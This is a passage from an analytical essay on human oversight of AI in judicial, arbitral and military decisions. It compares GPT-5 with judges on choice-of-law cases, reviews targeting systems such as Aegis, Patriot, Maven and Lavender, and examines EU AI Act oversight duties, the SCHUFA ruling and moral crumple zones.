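| South Dakota's standard | 26% | 64% | 100% |

In both states, judges were less accurate when the correct answer cut the woman's damages to a third. They also seem to have preferred the law of the place where the accident happened, even under South Dakota's standard. When the standard required the cap, both tendencies led to the wrong answer, and only about a quarter of judges got it right. The groups are small, but Klerman and Spamann found "at best weak evidence that the law matters".

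### How many of the errors were real?

Posner and Saran doubt that the judges who departed from the expected answer in South Dakota were always wrong. The standard lists the place of the injury and the place of the careless driving alongside the parties' homes, and the official comment says only that a shared home state is "likely" to matter most. One judge applied Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment had all happened there. Another judge could reasonably disagree about how much weight those facts deserve.

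Wyoming is the fairer test because its rule leaves judges little discretion. They still scored only about 77% under it, compared with 100% for GPT-5. The judges worked under time pressure and without the clerks and colleagues they would normally consult, so they may do better in their own courts.

GPT-5 had favourable conditions too, because it received every document it needed. Legal work outside an experiment often starts with finding the law, and Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026) reports more than 1,700 legal cases involving facts, precedents or laws invented by AI. The 200 runs are also more like asking one person the same question repeatedly than like polling 200 judges.

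Results for other models show that consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. Google's Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score, but OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 applied the law of the shared home state every time, which was always correct under the standard but never under the rule. A court that used GPT-4.1 for Wyoming cases would have eliminated noise but decided all of these cases incorrectly.

No judge saw a model's answer in either experiment, so neither tested a joint decision. If judges had seen GPT-5's advice, every override would have counted as an error, so their accuracy would have equalled the share of its answers they accepted. The two sides disagree about whether overriding it would really have been a mistake.

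### Equal treatment against discretion

The argument for following the rule is that people with the same injuries should receive the same compensation. At the rates in the Wyoming experiment, if 100 people in the injured woman's position had the same accident in Kansas, 67 would receive $250,000 and 33 would receive $750,000. Their injuries would not explain the $500,000 difference, and the drivers would have to pay much of the extra money. Someone who thinks the cap is unfair has a reason to abolish it for all 100 people, rather than only for the 33 who happen to get certain judges.

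Legal realists, who hold that judges do and often should look beyond formal rules, reply that the law develops partly because judges refuse to apply it mechanically. The judges who avoided the cap, for example, may have recognised a real injustice. Posner and Saran report that 14 state supreme courts have struck down caps on such damages, and Kansas's supreme court struck down this one in 2019, after the experiment.

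But the Kansas court changed the law openly, for everyone, in a judgment that explained why. In the experiment, most opinions did not mention the cap's effect on the woman's damages. This seems to me the weak point in the realist defence of what these judges did, because departing from a bad rule without saying so helps one party and leaves the rule in place for the next.

Judges can also follow a rule while objecting to it. In a published conversation about the first experiment, bankruptcy judge Norton and law professor Rapoport discuss what to do when the law compels a bad result. Norton says she will "hold my nose and do it", but may add a footnote saying she dislikes the result and may urge the higher court to reconsider.

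Some laws ask for discretion, and following rules strictly is then a mistake. South Dakota's standard is one example, and the law of war is another, since it requires weighing expected civilian deaths against military advantage. Language models have not handled this kind of weighing as people do. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals over about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to decide by justice, while the human participants balanced the two.

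Models don't always treat like cases alike, either. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) found that the order of evidence affected GPT-4o's verdicts in simplified criminal cases, and GPT-5.2's less strongly. The choice of model can matter much more. In an experiment described in Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, researchers asked models whether someone should break a contract for a better deal if the other side could be fully compensated. GPT-5 recommended breaking it 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. Two courts using different models could therefore disagree about almost every such case, even if each court was consistent.

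### Would you want law students to be judges?

Posner asked an audience this question in April 2026, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. He points out that GPT-4o decided the war-crimes appeal much as law students did, which counts against the model if experienced judges are better at judging than students.

The argument assumes that the judges differed from the students in this experiment because their judgment was better. Experience surely makes people better at much of a judge's work, such as managing a trial or assessing a witness, but it doesn't necessarily make them better at applying a precedent on paper. The judges may have put in less effort. They wrote 93 words of reasons on average, compared with the students' 163, and in three cases their reasons supported the opposite of the decision they had entered.

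The judges' decisions are also hard to explain as wisdom. They upheld the remorseful defendant's conviction 40% of the time when the precedent supported it and 83% of the time when the precedent supported letting him go. Judges moved by mercy should have upheld it less often when the precedent allowed them to let him go. With so few judges, the reversal may be due to chance, but then the experiment is weak evidence of either wisdom or bias.

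The model and the students also reasoned differently. Students discussed the effects of the decision on future behaviour in 63% of their explanations, while GPT-4o never did. Posner's comparison is a good reason not to assume that strict rule-following makes a good judge, but it does not show that the model decided this appeal worse than the judges.

### Reasons from someone who can be questioned

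Posner's other reservations do not depend on the students. He thinks that models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions, which leave out much of what influences judges, and that courts belong to a network of institutions that would be hard to reproduce in software. In a note they added to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a blog post that the language model Claude drafted, Posner and Saran doubt that many cases call for strict rule-following.

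He also warns that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. Ebrahimi Afrouzi goes further in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, arguing that even a correct prediction of a good judge's decision would rest on patterns in text instead of the kind of rationale a valid judgment needs.

The reasons human judges give can be just as misleading about their motives. In the war-crimes experiment, the defendant's character seems to have influenced the judges, yet none of them mentioned sympathy. If we rejected every decision whose stated reasons might not be the real ones, we would have to reject many human decisions too.

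A judge's reasons are valuable partly because other people can use them. A losing party can attack them on appeal, a later litigant can hold the judge to them, and legislators who dislike them can change the law. The judge also has to defend the result under her own name. Posner says of close cases, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". That is an argument for having a person adopt the decision and answer for it, but it still allows software to write the first draft, provided the person really checks it.

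### An AI system that drafts arbitration awards

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit body that helps parties settle disputes outside court, now offers such an arrangement for two-party construction disputes that need no oral hearing. The association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced it in November 2025. Using it is voluntary. The association trained the system on its past construction awards and on examples labelled by experts.

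Gorer's *AI Arbitration* (2026) describes a process in which software reads both sides' submissions, identifies the issues and summarises the case. The parties check that the software has understood their submissions. The software then drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews the reasoning, revises it if necessary and issues the final award.

Letting the parties check the summary is a sensible safeguard against factual mistakes, because each side knows its own case and has an interest in spotting omissions. But this check comes before the software applies the law, so the arbitrator is the main safeguard against normative error. He sees a finished, well-written draft before committing to an answer, and in some of the medical studies that order seemed to increase the harm from bad advice. He could record a provisional decision before opening the draft, although this would use up some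 of the time saved.

The American Arbitration Association (2025) advertises savings of at least 35% in cost and 20% to 25% in time. It published these figures before the system had issued any awards. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had still not issued one by March 2026. Once there are awards, it would be most useful to know how often arbitrators change the drafted outcome and whether independent experts agree with the changes. A very low rate of changes could mean that the drafts are excellent or that nobody is reading them closely. Most of these disputes are between businesses over money, so good results would not necessarily apply to prison sentences or child custody.

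### Advice about the judge instead of the case

Software can also help a judge without proposing a verdict. *Judicial Analytics and the Great Transformation of American Law* discusses using predictions to study judges. For instance, if a model can predict a judge's decision before being given any facts about the case, she may be making snap judgments.

Suppose a judge has decided 60 appeals on the same legal question. Software finds that she upheld 28 of 30 convictions when the defendant was unremorseful and 17 of 30 when he was remorseful. It shows her these figures after she has drafted her next decision but before she issues it. She might conclude that remorse has been influencing her improperly and reconsider her draft. Or she might decide that remorse should count, say so in her judgment and let a higher court rule on it. Either way, the reasons she publishes would be closer to her real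 ones.

If the model instead recommended upholding the conviction, the judge could accept the recommendation without noticing the pattern in her past decisions, or reject it because of the same unspoken sympathy. If the model had misunderstood the law, accepting its advice would also introduce a new error. A table of her past decisions avoids that risk because it doesn't recommend an outcome.

Such a table would not catch every normative error. A judge who always avoids the damages cap is consistent, and comparing her with colleagues would not reveal the error if they all avoid the cap too, just as Dutch officials shared the same strict reading of the law. Someone also has to decide which facts make two cases alike. In the South Dakota case, whether it matters where the driver rented the car is part of the legal question before the judge.

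## Military targeting: misidentification, proportionality and responsibility

Officers deciding whether to fire must work out what is in front of them and then whether the law of war allows them to attack it. A judge who is unsure how to apply a rule also has to check the facts and the law, but can usually take days to do so, while the officers sometimes have less than a minute.

### An airliner and two friendly aircraft

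On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iran Air passenger plane took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's military also used. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reports that the crew mistook the plane for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system of radar and computers that tracks many aircraft and ships at once. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the data Aegis collected were accurate.

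The error began when a sailor picked up an identification signal that Iranian F-14s used, probably from a military aircraft still on the ground, and linked it to the airliner. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* adds that another sailor looked for the plane in the published flight schedule and missed it, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and the schedule crossed a time zone. Less than a minute before the captain fired, a petty officer reported that the plane was descending towards the ship, although his own screen showed it climbing. The officer advising the captain passed this on without checking his own screen. The investigation suggests "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, meaning that people who already expect an attack may ignore data that do not fit.

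*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) presents the incident as a case of algorithm aversion, in which Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected the answer. The investigation contradicts this. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, so the crew had no correct answer to reject. They misread the data. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended looking at ways to show on the ship's large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, which suggests that the display may have made the data easier to misread. *The Vicennes incident* explores another explanation, that someone confused the airliner's computer-assigned track number with another aircraft's.

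During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operating Patriot, a highly automated air-defence system, trusted its software when it misidentified two friendly aircraft. The software classified a British Tornado as a radar-seeking missile and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Patriot units shot down both aircraft, killing three airmen. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that these were two of only 11 engagements by American Patriot units. The other nine were successful attacks on real missiles.

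Earlier tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but the crews' training did not cover this. Hawley describes a culture that emphasised "trusting the system without question", and warns against blaming operators too much for doing what the army had taught them.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks, but that in Iraq Patriot engaged nine missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft, even a tiny error rate is dangerous. Suppose the software detects every real missile but mistakes one flight in 10,000 for a missile. It would raise nine correct alarms and about four false ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong.

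The board recommended giving operators more control. That recommendation fits the Vincennes poorly, because the crew already controlled the decision and needed a clearer view of what the radar had recorded.

### What targeting software does now

Current targeting software combines satellite images, drone video, intercepted communications and intelligence reports. It searches them for objects or behaviour that match a stored description of a target, then ranks the matches for an analyst or commander to consider.

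The main American example is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026 an army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting unit that had more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status that *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) describes as long-term.

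Israel has used two systems, Gospel and Lavender, to help select targets in Gaza. How carefully people checked the results is disputed. Bo's *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* quotes an anonymous source who told +972 Magazine that he would spend about "20 seconds" on each of Lavender's targets, just to make sure the target was male. The magazine also reported that the army had checked a sample and found Lavender wrong about 10% of the time. The army denied using AI to identify militants, described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues cite later Washington Post reporting and conclude that the early accounts of approvals within seconds were probably incorrect.

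So neither the 20 seconds nor the 10% is established. If both were true, about 100 of every 1,000 people on the list would be there by mistake, and checking their sex would catch few of these mistakes because most of the people wrongly listed as fighters would also be men.

Ukrainian forces use the Delta, GisArta and Kropyva systems to combine data from battlefield sensors and produce recommendations. Ukraine's defence ministry has announced that its forces use Delta at every level. Wide use shows that soldiers find a system convenient, but not how often its recommendations are wrong.

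The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours using Maven, and 13,000 within a month. The US military has publicly confirmed using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). A thousand strikes in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but that isn't the time spent on each approval, because several teams can work at once and officers can approve targets before a war starts.

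On the first day, two American Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Bloomberg later investigated the strike, citing officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, relays Bloomberg's findings that old satellite images, other flawed intelligence, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI all contributed. Its headline is misleading because AI was one of several reported causes.

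EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven had recommended the site as a target. Retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person made the final decision. A United Nations mission found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. President Trump had blamed Iran before the investigation was finished. The deaths are well documented, but AI's role remains uncertain until the Pentagon publishes its review.

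There is also little sign so far that such software protects civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm, which increased after the technology arrived. AI may not have caused the increase, since the number of strikes or the rules for approving them may also have changed.

### Testing advice about aircraft

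Controlled experiments can at least show how people respond when they have only the information researchers give them. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) ran one in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants compared an aircraft's wings and tail with a guide to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy.

After five practice attempts, each person judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomized whether each suggestion was right or wrong. Over-reliance was most common among people who knew a little about AI and less common among those who knew more.

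Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier study who were of similar age and had attended university. The table covers the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the answer themselves.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in practice | 52% | 77% |
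| Rounds analysed | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong suggestion | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not switch after a correct suggestion | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

These percentages are shares of all rounds, whether the suggestion was correct or wrong. Kahn and colleagues estimate that, after adjusting for other differences, the public followed wrong suggestions 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%. If half of the suggestions were correct, as the design implies, both groups switched in roughly a tenth of the rounds with a correct suggestion.

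Kahn and colleagues treat the last row of the table as algorithm aversion, but that row probably exaggerates how often people rejected good advice. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds and received AI advice in four rounds out of nine, so we would expect about 524 easier rounds with AI advice, close to the 516 that Kahn and colleagues analysed. The analysis therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept her answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

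The difference in following wrong advice is more convincing, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't show that training caused it. The cadets were all at an American academy, took part three years after the public and could earn a small course bonus. They were also better at the task, while the public did little better than guessing during practice. The difference remained after adjusting for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but the groups may have differed in ways nobody measured.

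They also see good judgement in the fact that the cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is usually sensible, but in this experiment the description did not predict whether the suggestion was right. Patriot crews had also believed that their system was reliable. The experiment did not test what happens when software fails to raise an alert, and no lives depended on the cadets' decisions.

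### Deciding whether an attack is justified

Deciding whether to destroy a tank when a family lives next door takes a normative judgement as well as the perceptual task of recognising the tank in a drone video. The law of war's rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Commanders must also take all feasible precautions to avoid harming civilians, such as waiting until a street is empty.

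The two tasks overlap because whether the law protects someone can depend on what they are doing. Bo notes that many states admit it is hard to train software to recognise people who are surrendering, wounded or no longer fighting.

Critics of targeting software fear that its numbers will replace the commander's judgement about proportionality. They point to a 2011 American policy that set cut-offs for expected civilian deaths, above which a commander needed approval from someone more senior. The cut-offs determined who had to approve a strike, not whether it was lawful, but critics argue that they made any smaller number of deaths seem acceptable. By 2018 the Pentagon had dropped them from its doctrine.

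Suppose the cut-off is five, and software predicts that bombing an arms depot at noon will kill four civilians. The commander can approve the strike alone. But if bombing it at midnight would kill nobody and waiting is feasible, he must wait. If he can't wait, he still has to judge whether destroying the depot justifies four deaths. The cut-off doesn't help him make either decision. The estimate may also be too low, because such software often leaves out secondary explosions and later harm, such as the loss of a water supply.

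One argument for decision aids is that people can judge badly under stress. The Vincennes crew had accurate data but still believed they were under attack. A US Army planning handbook from 2023 warns that tired commanders begin to leave out important guidance, and it says commanders may develop just one plan when time is very short. Software could compare several plans in the same time, including ones that use a smaller weapon or strike at a later hour. It could also warn a commander that an image is years old or that a school stands nearby. These uses could help a commander take precautions without telling him how many deaths are acceptable.

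Armies may not use the software this way. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that militaries mainly use current systems to generate as many potentially valuable targets as possible.

Each side has a good point about a different part of the decision. Armies can test forecasts of how many people a strike will kill against what investigators find afterwards. If software predicted no civilian deaths in each of 100 strikes and investigators found deaths in 15, commanders would know not to rely on its predictions of zero deaths. But someone still has to judge how many deaths would be excessive and defend that judgment, as judges do when a legal standard leaves them discretion.

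### Who answers for a mistake?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in 2004. We usually hold a machine's maker or user responsible because they can predict and control what it does. Matthias argued that if a machine keeps learning while in use, neither may have enough control to be fairly blamed.

In 2007, Robert Sparrow applied this argument to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets themselves. He thought it could be unfair to blame programmers for choices they could not foresee, or commanders for choices they did not control, and that punishing a machine makes no sense. Since he also believed that fighting justly requires someone to be responsible for deaths, he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

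The usual reply is that the people who deploy a machine and set its limits remain answerable. A commander may not know which person the software will misidentify, but he can know that it misidentifies one in ten. If he uses it in a crowded city anyway, he has chosen to accept those mistakes. This fits the view of Kahn and colleagues that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

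It works less well if nobody told the commander about the errors. In the Patriot case, Hawley traces the failure to decisions by developers, trainers and commanders years before the war. That spreads responsibility over many people without removing it.

Heller (2023) objects to criticizing autonomous weapons for not being human. As Bo explains his argument, human soldiers already leave a responsibility gap, because a soldier who attacks a vehicle he genuinely mistakes for an enemy tank commits no war crime. The gap machines create should therefore worry us only if it is larger. Heller expects it to be smaller, since machines would misidentify fewer targets and would not be affected by fear, anger or human biases.

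The Vincennes case supports his claim that a responsibility gap already exists. People misread accurate data and 290 passengers died, yet the Pentagon cleared the crew, as the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reports. That gap matters when comparing soldiers with machines. Suppose, for illustration, that soldiers misidentify 50 targets in 1,000 attacks and courts can fairly punish someone for ten of those mistakes, leaving 40 for which nobody answers. If a machine makes 20 mistakes in the same 1,000 attacks, the gap is smaller even if nobody answers for any of them.

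Bo replies that we cannot fill in these numbers. Armies rarely publish how often their soldiers misidentify targets, and a machine's accuracy in tests may not carry over to a new battlefield. More fundamentally, most military AI works with people, so there may be no separate human and machine errors to count. The reports about Minab illustrate her point. If analysts left old images in the files, software recommended the site and an officer approved it, the mistake was neither purely human nor purely the machine's. CNAS (2017), a defence think tank, likewise attributes the Patriot losses to a mix of human and machine failures.

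Bo also denies that the existing gap is inevitable. War-crimes law deals mainly with intended harm, but she expects it to focus more on people who knowingly take serious risks or fail to supervise a system. She warns that courts could otherwise blame the nearest operator.

Heller, who answered his critics in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), could accept much of this and still ask whether fewer civilians die. To study this, investigators could compare whole operations with and without the software, given similar targets and rules, and would not need to divide the blame for each error. Bo's objection is stronger against the claim that accurate machines would make the responsibility gap unimportant. If a better system mistakenly kills 10 civilians instead of 20, the families of those 10 still have a reason to ask who approved the attack and what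 that person knew.

### What speed changes

Much depends on whether the people deciding control how much time they have. The captain of the Vincennes believed that a fighter was closing on his ship at five or six miles a minute, and a Patriot crew facing a real missile may die if it hesitates. In such cases there is a good argument for automation, or at least for displays that show the most important facts at a glance. When the target is a building, an attacker usually has time to look for newer images and ask whether children are there, unless the people or weapons inside are about to move.

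Speed also weakens Heller's argument from accuracy, because it can increase the number of attacks. An army that misidentifies 5% of 1,000 targets makes 50 mistakes. If software cuts the rate to 1% but lets the army strike 13,000 targets, the army makes 130 mistakes. The extra attacks might still save lives if they ended a war sooner, but Feldstein doubts that leaders have good grounds for assuming they will. O'Connor reported that the war with Iran was still going on after nine months.

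The effect of speed on proportionality depends on how commanders use the time they save. Suppose software cuts the preparation of a strike from two hours to ten minutes. The army could spend another half-hour checking for civilians and still finish three times as fast. If it instead used all the saved time to find more targets, commanders would have less time to weigh each one than they had without the software.

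Commanders make that choice, so speed excuses them less than it excuses the operator. An operator with 20 seconds per target can't fairly be blamed for missing what a proper check would have found. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours of work, which seven analyst posts staffed around the clock could finish in a day. A commander who decides not to staff those posts should answer for the mistakes the analysts would have caught.

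## European law: the duty to keep a person in charge

An operator who has only seconds to check a target cannot do it properly. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 tries to prevent similar situations in civilian life, but excludes systems used only for military purposes. Suppliers of high-risk AI systems will have to make human oversight possible, and organisations that use those systems will have to appoint people capable of it. The older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions made by a machine alone. Both laws are partly a response to the fear of a responsibility gap, since they require someone to be able to question the machine's output and answer for the result.

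### What overseers must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* (text as amended in July 2026) requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and to stop the system safely with a button or a similar control.

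The article also requires suppliers to enable overseers "to remain aware" that they may rely on the system automatically or too much, which it calls automation bias. That is a modest demand, because people can know about a bias and still have it, as the students taught about automation bias in the NASA simulator did.

A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on camera with those in a database. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Both people may come from the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator, according to the explanatory recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

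The benefit of a second check depends largely on how independent it is of the first. Suppose each person wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 4%. If the second person always agrees with the first, the figure stays at 20%. In the NASA follow-up, a second crew member made no difference to errors. Two independent checks also miss more true matches than one. If each person confirms 95% of true matches, both will confirm only about 90%.

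The two-person rule has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. It does not apply in these areas where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas could deprive someone of their liberty.

### What the organisation must provide

The Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system its deployer. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A trained official who needs a manager's permission for every override has little authority. One who must clear 200 cases in a morning arguably lacks support.

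Competence may also need checking more than once. If the fall in unaided detection in the Polish colonoscopy study was real, a doctor who can oversee the software competently when a hospital installs it could be less able to do so a few months later. The article sets no test for this and leaves deployers free to organise their staff.

Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think it poses a risk, they must tell the supplier and the authorities and suspend its use. For many kinds of system, they must also tell people that AI is making, or helping to make, decisions about them.

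Appointing competent overseers from among the officials who checked Dutch childcare claims would have helped little, because those officials had no score to override. Managers who could see which families the model was selecting would have had to oversee it.

### When the duties begin

As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives two new dates. Systems for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometric identification and deciding who gets public benefits, must comply from 2 December 2027. AI in products that already have their own safety rules must comply from 2 August 2028. The consultancy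 EY puts medical devices in the second group, so the later date applies to software that reads mammograms.

According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, systems already on the market before the relevant date come under these rules only if their design later changes significantly. A private clinic could therefore buy diagnostic software in July 2028 and use it for years without these duties, provided the design stayed much the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are unchanged.

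### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has been in force for much longer, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must generally be able to ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

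The word "solely" seems to make the rule easy to avoid. An organisation could pay someone to sign whatever the computer produces and then claim that a person had decided.

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, made that far more difficult. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. It disclosed her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors it used and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

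The court disagreed with SCHUFA about who had decided. It held that the word "decision" is broad enough to cover the calculation of a score, and nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. The score also had to affect OQ significantly, and the German court had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when a consumer's score was too low. The court therefore ruled that a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract.

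They also worried that SCHUFA's reading would leave a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally could not because it would not have the information.

Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the ruling depends on a finding of fact about how much banks relied on the score. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that bank staff's involvement made no difference because they followed the score almost every time.

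A nominal signature would fail this test. Suppose 1,000 applicants score below a bank's cut-off, and an employee must approve each refusal. She opens each file for a few seconds and signs 990 refusals. The score has determined nearly every outcome, so it counts as the decision. If she had read payslips, telephoned applicants and granted 300 of the loans, it would be much harder to argue that the score was the decision.

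The test measures a score's influence, which is not quite the same as an employee's carelessness, because a conscientious employee would also nearly always agree with a score that was nearly always right. The court did not say what rate of agreement is too high. Part of its reasoning depended on the score coming from a separate company, so it is less clear how the ruling applies to a hospital or agency that runs its own software. Such scores remain lawful under one of the exceptions, with the required safeguards.

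### Green's objection

Even an official who studies every file may be unable to tell when the machine is wrong. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies require, and that requiring it anyway makes faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. When something goes wrong, agencies and software suppliers can then blame the front-line staff who oversee an algorithm they did not choose.

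Green also identified the "rubber stamp" loophole in rules that apply only to fully automated decisions, which lets a bank have someone sign off on an automated decision and call it human. The SCHUFA ruling has since narrowed this loophole in Europe, but it does not resolve his first objection, because it does not make the person signing better at spotting errors.

The evidence supports Green more in some settings than in others. Radiologists often followed wrong AI suggestions when reading mammograms, while child-protection staff in Allegheny County resisted many faulty scores. A law that requires oversight everywhere will therefore reassure people even in settings where it does not protect them.

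Regulators may find it difficult to tell these places apart. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that ordinary compliance tests do not easily fit the requirement for effective oversight. An inspector can press the stop button to see whether the system halts, and can look at training certificates, but neither check shows how many wrong outputs the overseer would catch on a busy afternoon. The paper also lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among the countries that already require human involvement in some AI-driven decisions, though in less specific terms.

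Green would instead require institutions to justify an algorithm before anyone uses it. An agency would have to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the agency's proposed form of human oversight. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if it was approved.

The first stage is more convincing. Amsterdam did something similar when it tested and then abandoned its welfare model. The second stage offers less protection to people the public distrusts. Dutch politicians had demanded tougher checks on benefit claims, and a vote in 2013 might well have approved the risk model. Green's proposal also covers only government, so it would not apply to a private hospital or a bank.

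### What a person in charge can still do

One of the better arguments for the European rules is that the people affected by a decision can catch some errors, even if overseers miss most of them as they happen. A benefit claimant knows whether she sent a document, and a borrower knows whether a debt in his file is really his. But they need to learn that a machine was involved and reach someone with the power to change the result. The right to contest a decision lets them give an official new information about their own case, and checking that case is much easier than searching thousands of cases for unknown errors.

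A second argument is that a court can question a named official, such as a judge, about her decision. It can ask what she knew, why she agreed with the machine and whether she had time to check, and her answers may show who gave her an impossible task.

The power to stop a system can also matter more than the power to correct single cases. Suppose a fault will produce 1,000 wrong scores, and an overseer notices only 2% of them. If she corrects each one she notices, she fixes 20. If she recognises a pattern at the third error she notices and halts the system, on average about 150 wrong scores will have occurred and she will have prevented the other 850. An overseer who misses most errors can therefore still prevent many, provided the errors have a common cause and her managers do not simply switch the system back on. This is a good reason for Article 26 to require that overseers have authority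 as well as training.

### The nearest person takes the blame

A human operator who is named as responsible for an automated system may be blamed for failures they had little control over. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology rather than the person.

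Her first example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in an important tank, and the operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

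Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she argues that the blame stopped with them even though other people had designed a control room that gave misleading information and the plant's managers had ignored a recurring problem with clogged filters. She sees the same pattern in reactions to the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. She also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber had a safety driver at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, and when Elish wrote, that driver faced possible criminal charges.

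In a moral crumple zone, someone is held responsible for the harm, but it is the wrong person or only one of the right ones. This is almost the reverse of a responsibility gap, where nobody is. The AI Act could make crumple zones more likely, because an organisation that has appointed an overseer can easily blame that person. It could also make them less likely, because Article 26 requires organisations to support their overseers. If a hospital gives one nurse more alerts than anyone could read, it has failed to provide that support, and her lawyer can argue that the fault is not hers alone. The outcome will depend on whether courts and regulators consider the overseer's working conditions or only her final action.

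### What jurors make of an override

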